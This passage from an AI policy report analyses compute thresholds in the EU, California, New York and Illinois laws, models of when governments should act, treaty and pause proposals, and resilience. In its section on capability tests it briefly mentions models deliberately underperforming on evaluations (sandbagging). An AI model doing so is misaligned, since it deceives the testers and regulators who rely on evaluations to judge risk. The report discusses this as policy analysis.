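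The rebound may even speed up the spread of dangerous capabilities. Companies that spend more at the frontier reach those capabilities sooner, pay for more research into better methods and give followers stronger models to copy. They also encourage chip manufacturers to expand production. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, and governments have to track those chips even after the first buyers resell them.

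### Evidence that would favour each side

Reliable figures for the training compute of 2026 models would help most in answering this question. If the best models took several times 10²⁷ FLOP and developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute stayed months behind, that would support the view that governments can keep their leverage over frontier AI. A rise in the leading developers' share of the world's chips would also support it. Epoch AI thinks that share could grow considerably, since OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole.

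The objection would look much weaker if a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute took the lead and kept it. It would also look weaker if companies cut their spending on chips while their models kept improving at the same rate, because efficiency would then have started to replace compute. If companies cut spending after progress had stalled, that would instead suggest that the market was saturated, and smaller developers could then catch up because the leaders had little left to gain from their extra chips.

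Slower growth in training compute would not by itself show that the most capable models need fewer chips. Longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI thinks this could end around 2027, because a developer gains little from a very long run if it could start later with better chips and methods. Growth would then slow unless companies used more chips for each run. A government should therefore count the chips in the largest runs as well as the FLOP, since the number of chips is what makes a developer easy to find.

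The best test of whether inference compute can substitute for training compute would be a long, difficult task that only frontier models can currently do. If a model trained with a hundredth of their compute could match them on that task by using more compute at inference, training thresholds would lose much of their value.

A government that wants to know how long it can keep a particular capability from spreading would need more than these observations. It would have to pick a capability that worries it, such as Claude Mythos's ability to hack computer systems, and track the least compute needed to reproduce it and the fewest chips needed to run it. If only the largest developers could reproduce it after several years, compute controls would be more durable than most estimates of efficiency suggest. If an open-weight model could do the same on a few dozen chips within a year or two, controls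 on frontier training would no longer prevent anyone from obtaining that capability.

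## Compute thresholds in law and how they are kept up to date

A training compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a model or training run is subject to a legal duty or ban. The EU and three US states now have such thresholds in law. Each threshold is a guess about which models deserve attention, and it becomes less accurate as methods improve and training runs grow.

### The thresholds and who can change them

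The EU's AI Act sets the lower of the two main thresholds, at 10²⁵ FLOP. If a developer uses more than this to train a general-purpose model, regulators presume that the model poses "systemic risk". The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). The developer can try to show that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as the number of users and the quality of the training data.

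In the US, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to tell the government about their plans for models above these thresholds, how they protected the weights, and the results of their tests for dangerous behaviour. The 10²⁶ threshold was meant for future models, and by July 2024 no company had officially reported a model above it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

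Three states have since adopted the same 10²⁶ threshold. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model above that threshold. Anyone who trains one must publish basic information about it and report critical safety incidents. Heavier duties, such as publishing and following a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only if the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

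New York's RAISE Act originally paired its 10²⁶ FLOP threshold with a compute cost of more than $100 million. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, lawmakers replaced this with California's definition. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which also requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the three states' definitions as materially identical.

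| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Who can change it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The Commission | Enforceable from August 2026 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ (10²³ for biology) | The Commerce Secretary | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶, with a $500 million revenue test for the heavier duties | The legislature, with yearly advice due from January 2027 | Signed in September 2025 |
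| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | The legislature, with yearly advice from January 2028 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | The legislature, with yearly advice due from January 2029 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

California nearly let officials change the compute threshold themselves. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year, according to LegiPlex. Early drafts of SB 53 gave a similar power to the state's attorney general. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the final version only has the Department of Technology recommend changes, which take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

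New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets a new state office write rules to implement the law and add reporting requirements, but it doesn't expressly let the office change the definition of a frontier model. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) sets a January 2029 deadline for the first recommendations, two and a half years after the governor signed it. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a capability that needed 10²⁶ FLOP at the signing will need about 6 × 10²⁴ by then, or 3 × 10²³ if efficiency improves tenfold a year.

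Heim and Koessler thought that officials should check whether a threshold needs updating at least every couple of months. No state does so nearly that often. The European Commission could, because it can amend the number without a new law, but it has been slow to use that power. In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies (*EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, 2025). LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. In April 2026, the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

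### What counts towards the total

Two developers can report different compute totals for the same work, depending on which stages of training they count. The state laws count fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to a model. An explanatory passage in the EU's AI Act also counts the compute a developer uses to generate synthetic training data.

Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count only pre-training compute. They pointed out that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and that developers fine-tune the same model many times, so counting it would create a lot of paperwork and barely change the total. This was reasonable in 2024, but xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training, so the states' wording, which counts both, works better now. For example, if a developer used 6 × 10²⁵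 FLOP on each, the model would be above California's threshold, but it would be below that threshold if only pre-training counted.

California's definition of a "frontier developer" still has a gap. It covers anyone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. A company that downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it with little compute seems to fall outside that definition, however capable the resulting model is.

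### Why one number can't serve two purposes

A legislature might want a compute threshold to cover every model with a particular dangerous capability. Or it might want to cover only the few largest developers, because new dangers will probably appear there first and because small companies would struggle with much paperwork. One number can serve both purposes when the law passes. After that, the first purpose requires a lower threshold as training methods improve, and the second requires a higher one as the largest developers' training runs grow.

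If T is the original threshold, g is the yearly gain in efficiency and h is the yearly growth of the largest training runs, then after t years:

threshold for a fixed danger = T ÷ g^t

threshold for the largest developers = T × h^t

Suppose that a dangerous capability, X, takes 10²⁶ FLOP to reach today, and that only the handful of largest developers train with more than that. Suppose also that g is 3, h is 5 (Epoch AI's estimate for frontier language models since 2020) and a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute each year. Two years later, the options look like this:

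| What the government wants | Threshold (FLOP) | Compute cost of a run at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| To catch every model with X | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | $7 million |
| To leave the law alone | 10²⁶ | $62 million |
| To catch only the largest developers | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | $1.6 billion |

A company that trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP that year, at a cost of about $31 million, has more than enough compute to reach X, so a government that fears X has to cover it. A government that wants to supervise only the largest developers has to exempt it, since its run is a fiftieth of the new frontier threshold. Keeping the legal threshold at 10²⁶ serves neither government, because it misses this company and covers others whose runs are 25 times smaller than the leaders'.

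The two correct thresholds already differ by a factor of 225, and the gap grows 15-fold every year. If g is 10, the lower threshold falls to 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. That much compute would cost about $600,000, which many university laboratories could afford.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about twice the EU threshold to train, while DeepSeek-V3, a better model, took only a third of it. The threshold therefore covers GPT-4 but not the more capable DeepSeek-V3. That may be fine if the purpose is to supervise developers at the frontier, because by the end of 2024 a model slightly better than GPT-4 was no longer at the frontier. But if the purpose is to identify models with the capabilities that worried people about GPT-4, the threshold was already inadequate less than two years after GPT-4's release.

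California's lawmakers explicitly chose to follow the frontier. Their findings describe a need to do so "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They put off the problem of fixed dangers, adding that smaller or trailing developers may pose catastrophic risks in future and that a further law may then be necessary. The EU's text also leans towards the frontier. It defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and Heim and Koessler infer from this that the threshold should move as the frontier does.

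A fixed threshold will cover more and more models as the compute used to train frontier models grows. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection that the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The revenue test will exempt some of their developers from the heavier duties.

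### Advice on when to raise or lower the number

Heim and Koessler treat the rate of efficiency gains as an upper limit on how fast a threshold for a fixed danger might have to fall, since a given capability can become less dangerous. If software companies have repaired the flaws that a hacking model can exploit, or if AI turns out to help defenders more than attackers, regulators can lower the threshold more slowly, leave it alone or even raise it.

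They also expect regulators to learn. A government that knows little about what models can do might reasonably start with a low threshold as a precaution, then raise it if the models it catches turn out to be harmless. (The reverse is possible too, if society adapts more slowly than capabilities spread.)

Cheaper hardware lets more people train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP but does not make such a model more capable. The AI Act mentions both "algorithmic improvements" and "increased hardware efficiency" as grounds for changing the threshold, and Heim and Koessler suspect that its drafters confused the two. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold aimed at a fixed danger, whereas cheaper chips are at most a reason to raise one, to reduce the burden on small developers and the officials who would have to supervise them.

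Another option, mentioned by Heim and Koessler, is a threshold that automatically stays at a tenth of the compute of the largest model at any given time. This would suit a government that cares about the frontier, but somebody would have to know how much compute the largest model took. The threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP if that model were Grok 4, or 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP if it were GPT-4.5 and the outside estimate that Mertens and colleagues used is right. A developer whose model used an amount of compute between those figures couldn't tell whether the law applied to it. A regulator would therefore need confidential reports from the leading developers before it could tell everyone else what the threshold was.

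The compute threshold implied by New York's abandoned cost test would also have risen without amendment, because $100 million buys more compute each year as chips get cheaper. But it would have risen by a factor of only 1.5 a year, much more slowly than the compute used in the leading developers' training runs. To track a fixed level of danger, the threshold would have needed to fall, since more efficient algorithms need less compute to reach the same capability.

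### Compute as a first filter

Despite these problems, Heim and Koessler defend thresholds as a way for regulators to decide which models to look at more closely. They argue that more training compute generally gives a lower loss, a lower loss generally gives a more capable model, and a more capable model can generally do more harm. Each relationship is loose, so compute is a very crude guide to risk, and regulators shouldn't use it to decide which safeguards a developer needs.

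They propose that more burdensome duties should depend on better measurements. Passing a FLOP threshold should trigger duties that are fairly cheap and easy to reverse, such as notifying the government and testing the model. The test results should then determine which expensive duties apply. A developer might have to secure its model's weights from the start as a precaution, but it could relax the security if the tests showed that the model was harmless. Regulators in other fields take a similar approach. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create, because a user count is an easy way to identify platforms worth examining.

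Compute is a practical measure for legal thresholds. A developer can work out how much compute it will use before training starts, so a regulator can act before the model exists. A cloud company can confirm the figure without seeing the data or the code. A developer that cuts compute to stay under the threshold will also usually get a worse model, but it could stay under a benchmark threshold simply by training the model to do badly on that benchmark.

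Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in 2024 that the link between compute and risk is too unstable for fixed numbers and that thresholds may soon be obsolete. Much of the evidence on efficiency supports her. If the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold a year, then 10²⁵ FLOP is enough to reach a higher level of capability each year. Researchers disagree on the exact rate. Extra compute at inference weakens the link further.

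Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misdescribes what existing laws use thresholds for. They accept that compute is a crude measure, citing her, but argue that it can still be a good filter if a more careful examination follows. They also expect the link to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust.

This answers only half of the objection. Later tests can clear a harmless model that the filter catches, after some extra paperwork, but a dangerous model that the filter misses gets no later tests. Even the executive order's special threshold for biology was a thousand times too high to catch AlphaFold. Heim and Koessler are themselves unsure whether thresholds make sense for biological models, which need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models and depend more on the quality of their data. They would leave some low-compute dangers to other rules.

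For general-purpose models, they suggest a safety margin. According to the studies they cite, developers can improve a model after pre-training by as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute would. A regulator could therefore set the threshold about ten times lower to allow for improvements that nobody has invented yet. A margin of that size would have just about covered the gains from early reasoning models, but a one-time margin can't keep up with improvements that arrive every year.

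Heim and Koessler have the better case if the filter is for supervising frontier developers. Performance at the frontier still depends mostly on compute, as Mertens and colleagues found, so filtering by FLOP count should catch most of the best models. Hooker has the better case if the filter is for catching a fixed danger, because the least compute that any developer needs to reach a low, fixed level of performance has fallen much too fast for a threshold to keep up.

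Her worry about obsolescence also looks better founded than it did in 2024, mostly because of how governments have behaved. Heim and Koessler's defence depends on somebody keeping the number up to date. The only two thresholds that officials could change on their own authority were the EU's, which the Commission has been slow to revise, and the executive order's, which no longer exists. Keeping the number up to date would matter even more for a ban on training above a threshold, because a ban has no second stage in which to correct a mistake.

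### Alternatives and how they fail

A threshold could be set in effective compute, which adjusts FLOP for efficiency gains. The same number would then always correspond to about the same capability, so a threshold aimed at a fixed danger would not need to be lowered repeatedly. This would not help a government that wants to cover only the largest developers, because more developers would pass the threshold each year.

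A threshold set in effective compute is hard to apply because someone has to measure how much efficiency has improved. Suppose a law sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute by 2026 standards, and a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2028. The run counts as 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just below the threshold, if efficiency has improved threefold a year, but as 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the threshold, if it has improved tenfold a year. Both rates are well within the published range. A regulator could measure each developer's own efficiency instead, but it would first have to choose a performance test and a stage of training at which to apply it, and then obtain details that companies guard closely. Heim and Koessler recommend that governments not use effective compute for now. They think it works better inside companies, which have the necessary data and already use it to decide when to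 test a model during training.

Capability tests measure something closer to what governments worry about than compute does. If the danger is that a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, testers can try to find out whether it can, regardless of how many FLOP the developer used. But good tests need experts, access to the model and a lot of time, and a negative result is hard to trust. Testers may have worded their questions badly, since small changes in wording can produce very different answers. A company might choose easy tests or train its model to fail hard ones. The model might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Nobody can test a model before it exists, so a government that relies only on tests can't require precautions during training.

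A government also has to decide which models must be tested. Testing every model would be unreasonable, and leaving the choice to developers would miss the careless ones. Capability tests therefore still need a first filter to select which models to test.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan have proposed "entity-based regulation", which puts duties on large AI developers as firms instead of on individual models. GPT-5's training compute was roughly 10²⁶ FLOP, almost exactly the threshold in the state laws. It would be odd if OpenAI's duties for a leading model depended on a few per cent of its training compute. A rule based on a firm's revenue or research budget avoids this problem, and it also covers what the firm does with models it hasn't released. Efficiency gains don't undermine it, because a company that spends billions of dollars on AI is easy to identify even if its latest model took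 little compute.

Rules that target big companies are good for supervising the frontier but useless against a small developer with a dangerous model. Revenue is also a poor measure of a developer funded mainly by investors. A start-up could raise a few hundred million dollars, train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and sell almost nothing, and the state laws would then apply only their lighter duties.

The states already combine compute with the size of the firm, applying their heavier duties only to developers that pass both the compute threshold and the revenue test. Each test added this way can only shrink the group covered, which spares small companies but can't catch a dangerous model that one of the tests misses. The EU effectively requires only one of two conditions, since a model can fall under the stricter rules through its compute or through a decision by the Commission. The Commission can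 therefore cover a model like DeepSeek-V3 that the compute threshold misses, provided that it notices the model. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability tests to find the most capable models, and with the number of users to find the most widely used ones.

None of these combinations removes the conflict between the two purposes, but a law could use a separate threshold for each. The upper threshold would rise with the frontier and trigger the full set of duties, while the lower one would fall as methods improve and trigger only a notification and a few standard tests. The EU already has a similar system. According to Digital Magazin, its rules for general-purpose models start at 10²³ FLOP, with documentation and copyright duties, and stricter rules start at 10²⁵. But neither threshold adjusts automatically, and the lower one doesn't require tests for dangerous capabilities.

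The lower threshold would be workable for only a few years. Starting from 10²⁵ FLOP, it would reach 10²³ in about four years if it fell threefold a year, or in two years if it fell tenfold. A training run of that size costs about $140,000 at today's prices, and 16 H100s can finish it in six months. At 10²³ FLOP, the duty to notify would fall on university laboratories and small start-ups, and a regulator would be unlikely to find anyone who ignored it.

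## What the loss of leverage implies for when to act

The case for acting early depends on how much leverage governments would lose by waiting and how much they would learn, for example about whether the danger is real.

### A two-period illustration

A simple model shows how these two considerations trade off. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are arbitrary.

A future kind of AI model will cause harm H with probability p, and is otherwise harmless. A government can restrict training now, or wait until it knows whether the danger is real and restrict training only if it is. Restricting training imposes a burden c, whether the government does it early or late. An early restriction prevents a share L0 of the harm, and a late one prevents a smaller share, L1, because by then more people can train the model on chips that the government doesn't control.

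Restricting training now prevents expected harm of p × H × L0 and costs c for certain. Waiting prevents only p × H × L1, but its expected cost is p × c, since the government adopts the rule only if the danger is real. Acting now is therefore better if:

p × H × (L0 − L1) > (1 − p) × c

The left side is the expected harm that the government can no longer prevent if it waits. The right side is what it expects to save by not adopting an unnecessary rule.

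Suppose a threat has a 10% chance of being real (p = 0.1) and would do 100 units of harm (H = 100). Acting now would prevent 60% of that harm (L0 = 0.6) but impose a burden equal to 2 units (c = 2). Waiting to learn whether the threat is real saves 1.8 units on average, because the government avoids the burden in the 90% of cases where it isn't. If leverage falls to 0.3 during the wait, expected harm rises by 3 units, so the government should act now. If leverage falls only to 0.5, expected harm rises by 1 unit, so the government should wait. Acting and waiting are equally good if leverage falls to 0.42.

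In both cases, an early rule prevents 6 units of expected harm at a cost of 2, so it is better than doing nothing, but waiting may be better still. The less a rule costs, the smaller the loss of leverage needed to justify adopting it early. If the rule cost 0.2 instead of 2, the government should act now even if waiting would reduce its leverage only from 0.6 to 0.58.

How far leverage falls depends on what the government wants to control. The compute needed for a fixed capability may fall tenfold in a year, so L1 could be far below L0. At the frontier, the best AI systems keep needing more compute, so L1 could be almost equal to L0. In that case, the model gives little reason to hurry.

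### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out harm that occurs while the government waits. If a real danger would cause 20 units of harm before the government acted, an early rule would prevent 60% of that too, which adds 1.2 to the left side of the inequality. Acting now would then be better even if leverage fell only to 0.5.

It also treats L1 as fixed, although an early rule can change how much leverage a government has later. A register of chips makes them easier to find in future. Export controls may reduce that leverage if they speed up a rival's own chip-making.

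The assumption that waiting reveals the truth matters even more. If the government would recognise a real danger in time with probability q, the value of waiting is q × p × (H × L1 − c). With L1 at 0.5, that comes to 4.8 × q, while acting now is worth 4. Waiting is better only if the government has more than a five-in-six chance of recognising a real danger in time.

Some critics reject the use of p altogether. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no proper foundation. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of earlier accidents, and poker players can calculate their odds from the rules. Forecasters of AI risk have no comparable record or rules, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Differences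 that large would change the decision about when to act. With L1 at 0.3, acting now is better than waiting if p is above about 6%, but at 1% an early rule would cost more than the expected harm it prevented.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would remain useful, or at least harmless, even if the assumptions behind them were wrong. That is a sensible response to not knowing p, and it favours cheap measures over expensive ones.

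### Losses that governments could not reverse

Barnett's *The Closing Window* is largely about what governments could fail to notice while they wait. These are his ratings of how hard it would be to reverse each of the fifteen ways in which they could lose the ability to restrain AI:

| Area | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Owners defeating the monitoring of their chips |
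| Training thresholds | Continued algorithmic progress; new paradigms and inference scaling | Training spread across many sites; failure of limits on research | |
| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can run and copy itself without human help | | |
| Politics | | Society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes | Influence of AI companies; states' refusal to accept inspections; lack of enforcement |

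One kind of loss can lead to another. By Barnett's account, eight of the fifteen could directly lead to someone developing a catastrophically dangerous model, which would be almost impossible to reverse. One of the eight is states' refusal of inspections. Governments could change their minds in a year, but a model trained in the meantime would still exist.

Deleting the model wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that no copies remain. Ordinary training puts copies of the weights on many chips and saves further copies along the way. A developer could also secretly keep a copy more easily than an outsider could steal one, because it controls the hardware.

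Barnett claims that governments can't see the points of no return in advance, partly because nobody knows how to test whether a model could set off a chain of AI-led research that ends in catastrophe. In terms of the two-period model, he thinks q is low.

His ratings are one researcher's judgements, and he works at MIRI, which wants a halt. The claim about invisible thresholds is plausible, but it is an equally good reason to act at any time, including five years ago, and it gives governments no way to tell whether they are already too late. It is therefore a better argument for precautions that impose little burden than for those that impose a heavy one.

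Cheap precautions are what Barnett recommends in this paper, which doesn't call for a halt. He has five suggestions:

- Governments should find existing stockpiles of chips, require new chips to prove where they are in order to work, and encourage small customers to rent chips from large data centres instead of buying them.
- They should keep chip-making equipment out of countries that are unlikely to accept inspections.
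- They should pay for research into monitoring that can tell training from inference and can withstand tampering by a state.
- They should require AI companies to report capabilities, incidents and chip stockpiles, and protect employees who report problems.
- The US and China should start exchanging information, such as the locations of their large data centres.

He expects these measures to cost relatively little. He also accepts that they would matter less to a government that relied mainly on legal liability or companies' own safety reports.

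### A treaty that limits research as well as compute

Barnett wants governments to remain able to impose the restrictions in the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues. The US and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Members would locate existing chips, track new ones, and move all but the smallest clusters into monitored data centres, where people could still run existing AI models. A member that suspected a violation could respond first with diplomacy and sanctions, and eventually with action to disrupt the project.

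DeepSeek's R1, whose weights are already public, took about four times as much compute as the treaty would allow. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows how much training is dangerous, and they consider a limit that is too high far worse than one that is too low. They want the ban to last until researchers know how to build superintelligent AI safely, which could take decades.

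A limit on compute couldn't last that long by itself. If the coalition kept the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would fit under it in 4.2 years if requirements fell threefold a year, or in two years if they fell tenfold. The coalition could keep lowering the limit, but it would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. Eventually ordinary home computers would be powerful enough to be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

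They therefore want to ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or that would undermine inspections. Steady progress is one reason for the ban. Another is that progress can come in jumps, which would give inspectors little warning. The Transformer, for example, provided about two years' worth of improvement at once. A third is that researchers might find an approach other than deep learning that needs far less compute. Limits on chips would not prevent this research, since Barnett's study of compute caps found that many past innovations needed very little hardware.

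Enforcing such a ban would mean watching people as well as chips. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and watch for unfamiliar methods in the training runs the treaty allows. Barnett points out that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that states may not open classified programmes to inspection. If AI systems learn to do the research themselves, interviewing people will achieve much less.

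Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They argue that if a government wants a long halt, it has to restrict research, because limits on compute alone will fail. The evidence on efficiency supports that argument, but it doesn't show that a long halt is desirable. Someone who finds limits on research unacceptable could reasonably conclude that a long halt isn't an option.

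### Whether a short delay is worth having

Fast progress in efficiency strengthens the case for acting early only while governments still have enough leverage to lose. If L0 has already fallen to 0.15, an early rule prevents only 1.5 units of expected harm at a cost of 2, so the government should not adopt it unless it learns that the danger is real.

Kapoor and Narayanan think that efforts to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading have already reached this point. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they estimate that publicly available models trail the best models by a few months at most. If controls can't delay the spread longer than that, they argue, governments should concentrate on preparing for it.

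One reply is that the gap depends on the leaders continuing to train better models. Followers copy those models and learn from them what is possible. A rule that kept the leaders from training a model would give followers nothing to copy, so it could gain more time than a rule that only tried to hold the followers back. Even so, Scher and colleagues guess that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into a pause by the US alone, and that a US–Chinese pause not enforced elsewhere would last perhaps a couple of years.

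Whether a few months are useful also depends on what people do with them. Software companies can fix many flaws in four months, but building factories for vaccines and protective equipment takes much longer.

When the danger is that people lose control of AI, the value of extra time depends on how quickly safety research progresses. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company that divides its chips between serving customers, safety research and making its models more capable. In his main scenario, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the regulator allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. That would take about 17 months if the company used all its chips for safety research, and the company has 30 months before a rival catches up. If safety research were half as productive as he assumes, it would take 34 months, and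 no policy could meet both the safety limit and the deadline.

Gan takes his inputs from the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. His model also gives a reason not to pause too early, because later research may be more productive. But a later pause can't undo the risks that a company took before the pause began. The objection to pausing too early is a good reason for governments to decide how they will use the extra time before they impose a pause.

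### Rules that miss their target

Early rules rest on guesses about a technology that is still changing, and they can stay in force after those guesses are out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that regulation can fix categories too soon. For example, a law might label all uses of AI in insurance "high-risk", even though some insurers use it to decide claims and others use it only to read scanned forms.

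They also cite the US government's attempts to control encryption. Officials restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that the government should always be able to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Courts and later administrations removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. If the restrictions had lasted, that early mistake would have done enormous harm.

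Late rules can be badly aimed too. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Institute for Progress (IFP), warns that a government without a plan may act hastily once the public is alarmed. Its example is a proposed ban on new data centres, which would slow risky research but also prevent people from using AI for anything else.

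Evidence is mixed on whether AI rules are hard to remove. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order after fifteen months, and his administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule within four months. The EU's threshold has stayed in place long after many people concluded it was outdated. Rules that a president makes alone are easy to remove, so they are a poor basis for lasting policy.

Giving the rule an expiry date can change the result of the two-period model. If the government can drop an unnecessary rule halfway through, the loss from the mistake falls from 2 to 1, and the expected saving from waiting falls from 1.8 to 0.9. Acting now is then slightly better even if leverage falls only from 0.6 to 0.5. This works only if the legislature lets the rule expire, and even then companies may never recover some of their costs.

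### What happens when a cap ends

A cap on training doesn't stop companies from buying chips or, unless it also covers research, from finding better methods. When the cap ends, they may be able to use all of those chips and methods at once.

The size of the jump depends on what the government restricted. Suppose a cap holds the largest training runs at a fixed number of FLOP for two years, while the compute that companies could have used grows fivefold a year. The first run after the cap could be 25 times as large as the last one before it. Better methods wouldn't add to this jump, since developers would already have used them in the runs that the cap allowed. But if developers had stopped training altogether, two years of threefold annual gains in efficiency would also take effect at once, and effective compute would increase 225-fold. Without any pause, companies would have made the same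 gains in steps, and testers could have examined the models along the way.

A regulator can reduce the jump by lifting the cap gradually. Gan calculates how this could work for a company whose compute doubles every six months and which normally uses half of it to improve its models. After a one-year pause, the company could follow its original schedule, a year late, with only an eighth of its compute. The rest could go to safety research or serving customers. If the company immediately returned to using half, it would have four times as much compute for improving its models as at the same stage of the original schedule, and by his rule of thumb the work would go twice as fast.

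A gradual exit requires the government to keep enforcing limits just when companies most want them gone. The cap must also be lifted deliberately, because if a treaty collapsed, every member could start training at once. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country could break out of their treaty quickly because its chips would still exist. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might give other countries a decade or more to react, but people would lose the use of existing AI, which Scher and colleagues considered too great a loss.

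This objection applies to caps and pauses, especially those a government may not be able to sustain. It gives no reason to avoid monitoring or reporting duties, which leave companies free to train models.

### Whether to restrict AI or prepare for its spread

As training gets cheaper, a government that wants to keep a capability from spreading has to watch more people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to require "increasingly draconian measures". In a later essay, they describe how a government might begin with export controls, then license companies, restrict open-weight models and finally decide what research anyone may publish. They contrast this with nuclear weapons, where inspectors can concentrate on enriched uranium. They think AI has no equally lasting bottleneck, and that one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat the whole system of controls.

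They would rather invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, software engineers have long had free tools that find security flaws far faster than any person can. Attackers had the same tools, but defenders used them on their own systems first and could examine those systems more closely. For biology, they suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI. They add that restrictions can make society more fragile. If only a few companies are allowed to build powerful models, a flaw in one model affects everyone who depends on it, and few outside researchers can study the model.

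Scher and colleagues agree with much of this reasoning. They also expect falling training costs to make chip controls unbearably intrusive, so they want to slow the fall by limiting research. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose such limits because they consider them illegitimate and probably unworkable. They and Scher's group disagree mainly about whether defences can succeed and how bad a failure could be. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment (an AI system pursuing harmful goals of its own) a speculative risk, one that further research might show to be zero. For Scher and colleagues, it is the main reason for their proposed treaty.

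Defence looks hardest in biology. According to IFP, attackers mostly need information and practical know-how, which AI can provide, while defenders need factories, stockpiles and equipment, which take longer to put in place. Even in computer security, where defenders have advantages, Kapoor and Narayanan expect a rough transition for schools, hospitals and power grids. They also admit that the US government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires.

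For a capability that will spread anyway, resilience is the only one of these policies that still helps after the controls have failed. But resilience takes time to build, and controls can provide some of that time by delaying the spread. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this for mild measures. They think testing models before release could give defenders a useful head start, and they call export controls on chips a modest intervention. Falling leverage therefore doesn't force governments to choose between resilience and all controls, but it is a good reason not to rely on controls alone.

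### Building the ability to monitor

The timing argument most strongly supports measures that keep later options open. In the two-period model, suppose leverage would fall to 0.3 if the government did nothing, but only to 0.5 if it spent a small amount, m, on monitoring now. Restricting training now is worth 4, and waiting without monitoring is worth 2.8. Monitoring now and restricting later is worth 4.8 − m, which makes it the best choice if m is less than 0.8.

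IFP proposes a programme of this kind in response to an open letter from July 2026, in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to develop ways to "pace" AI research done by AI systems. Fist, Khan and colleagues say in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of their report, that they aren't sure whether slowing this research would do more good than harm. But they argue that without preparation, the kind of slowdown they prefer would be impossible.

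They looked for policies that would be cheap or useful even if the danger never appeared. A policy also had to target only serious and irreversible harms, avoid slowing the use of existing AI or putting careful companies and countries at a disadvantage, and create no new regulator that someone could easily misuse.

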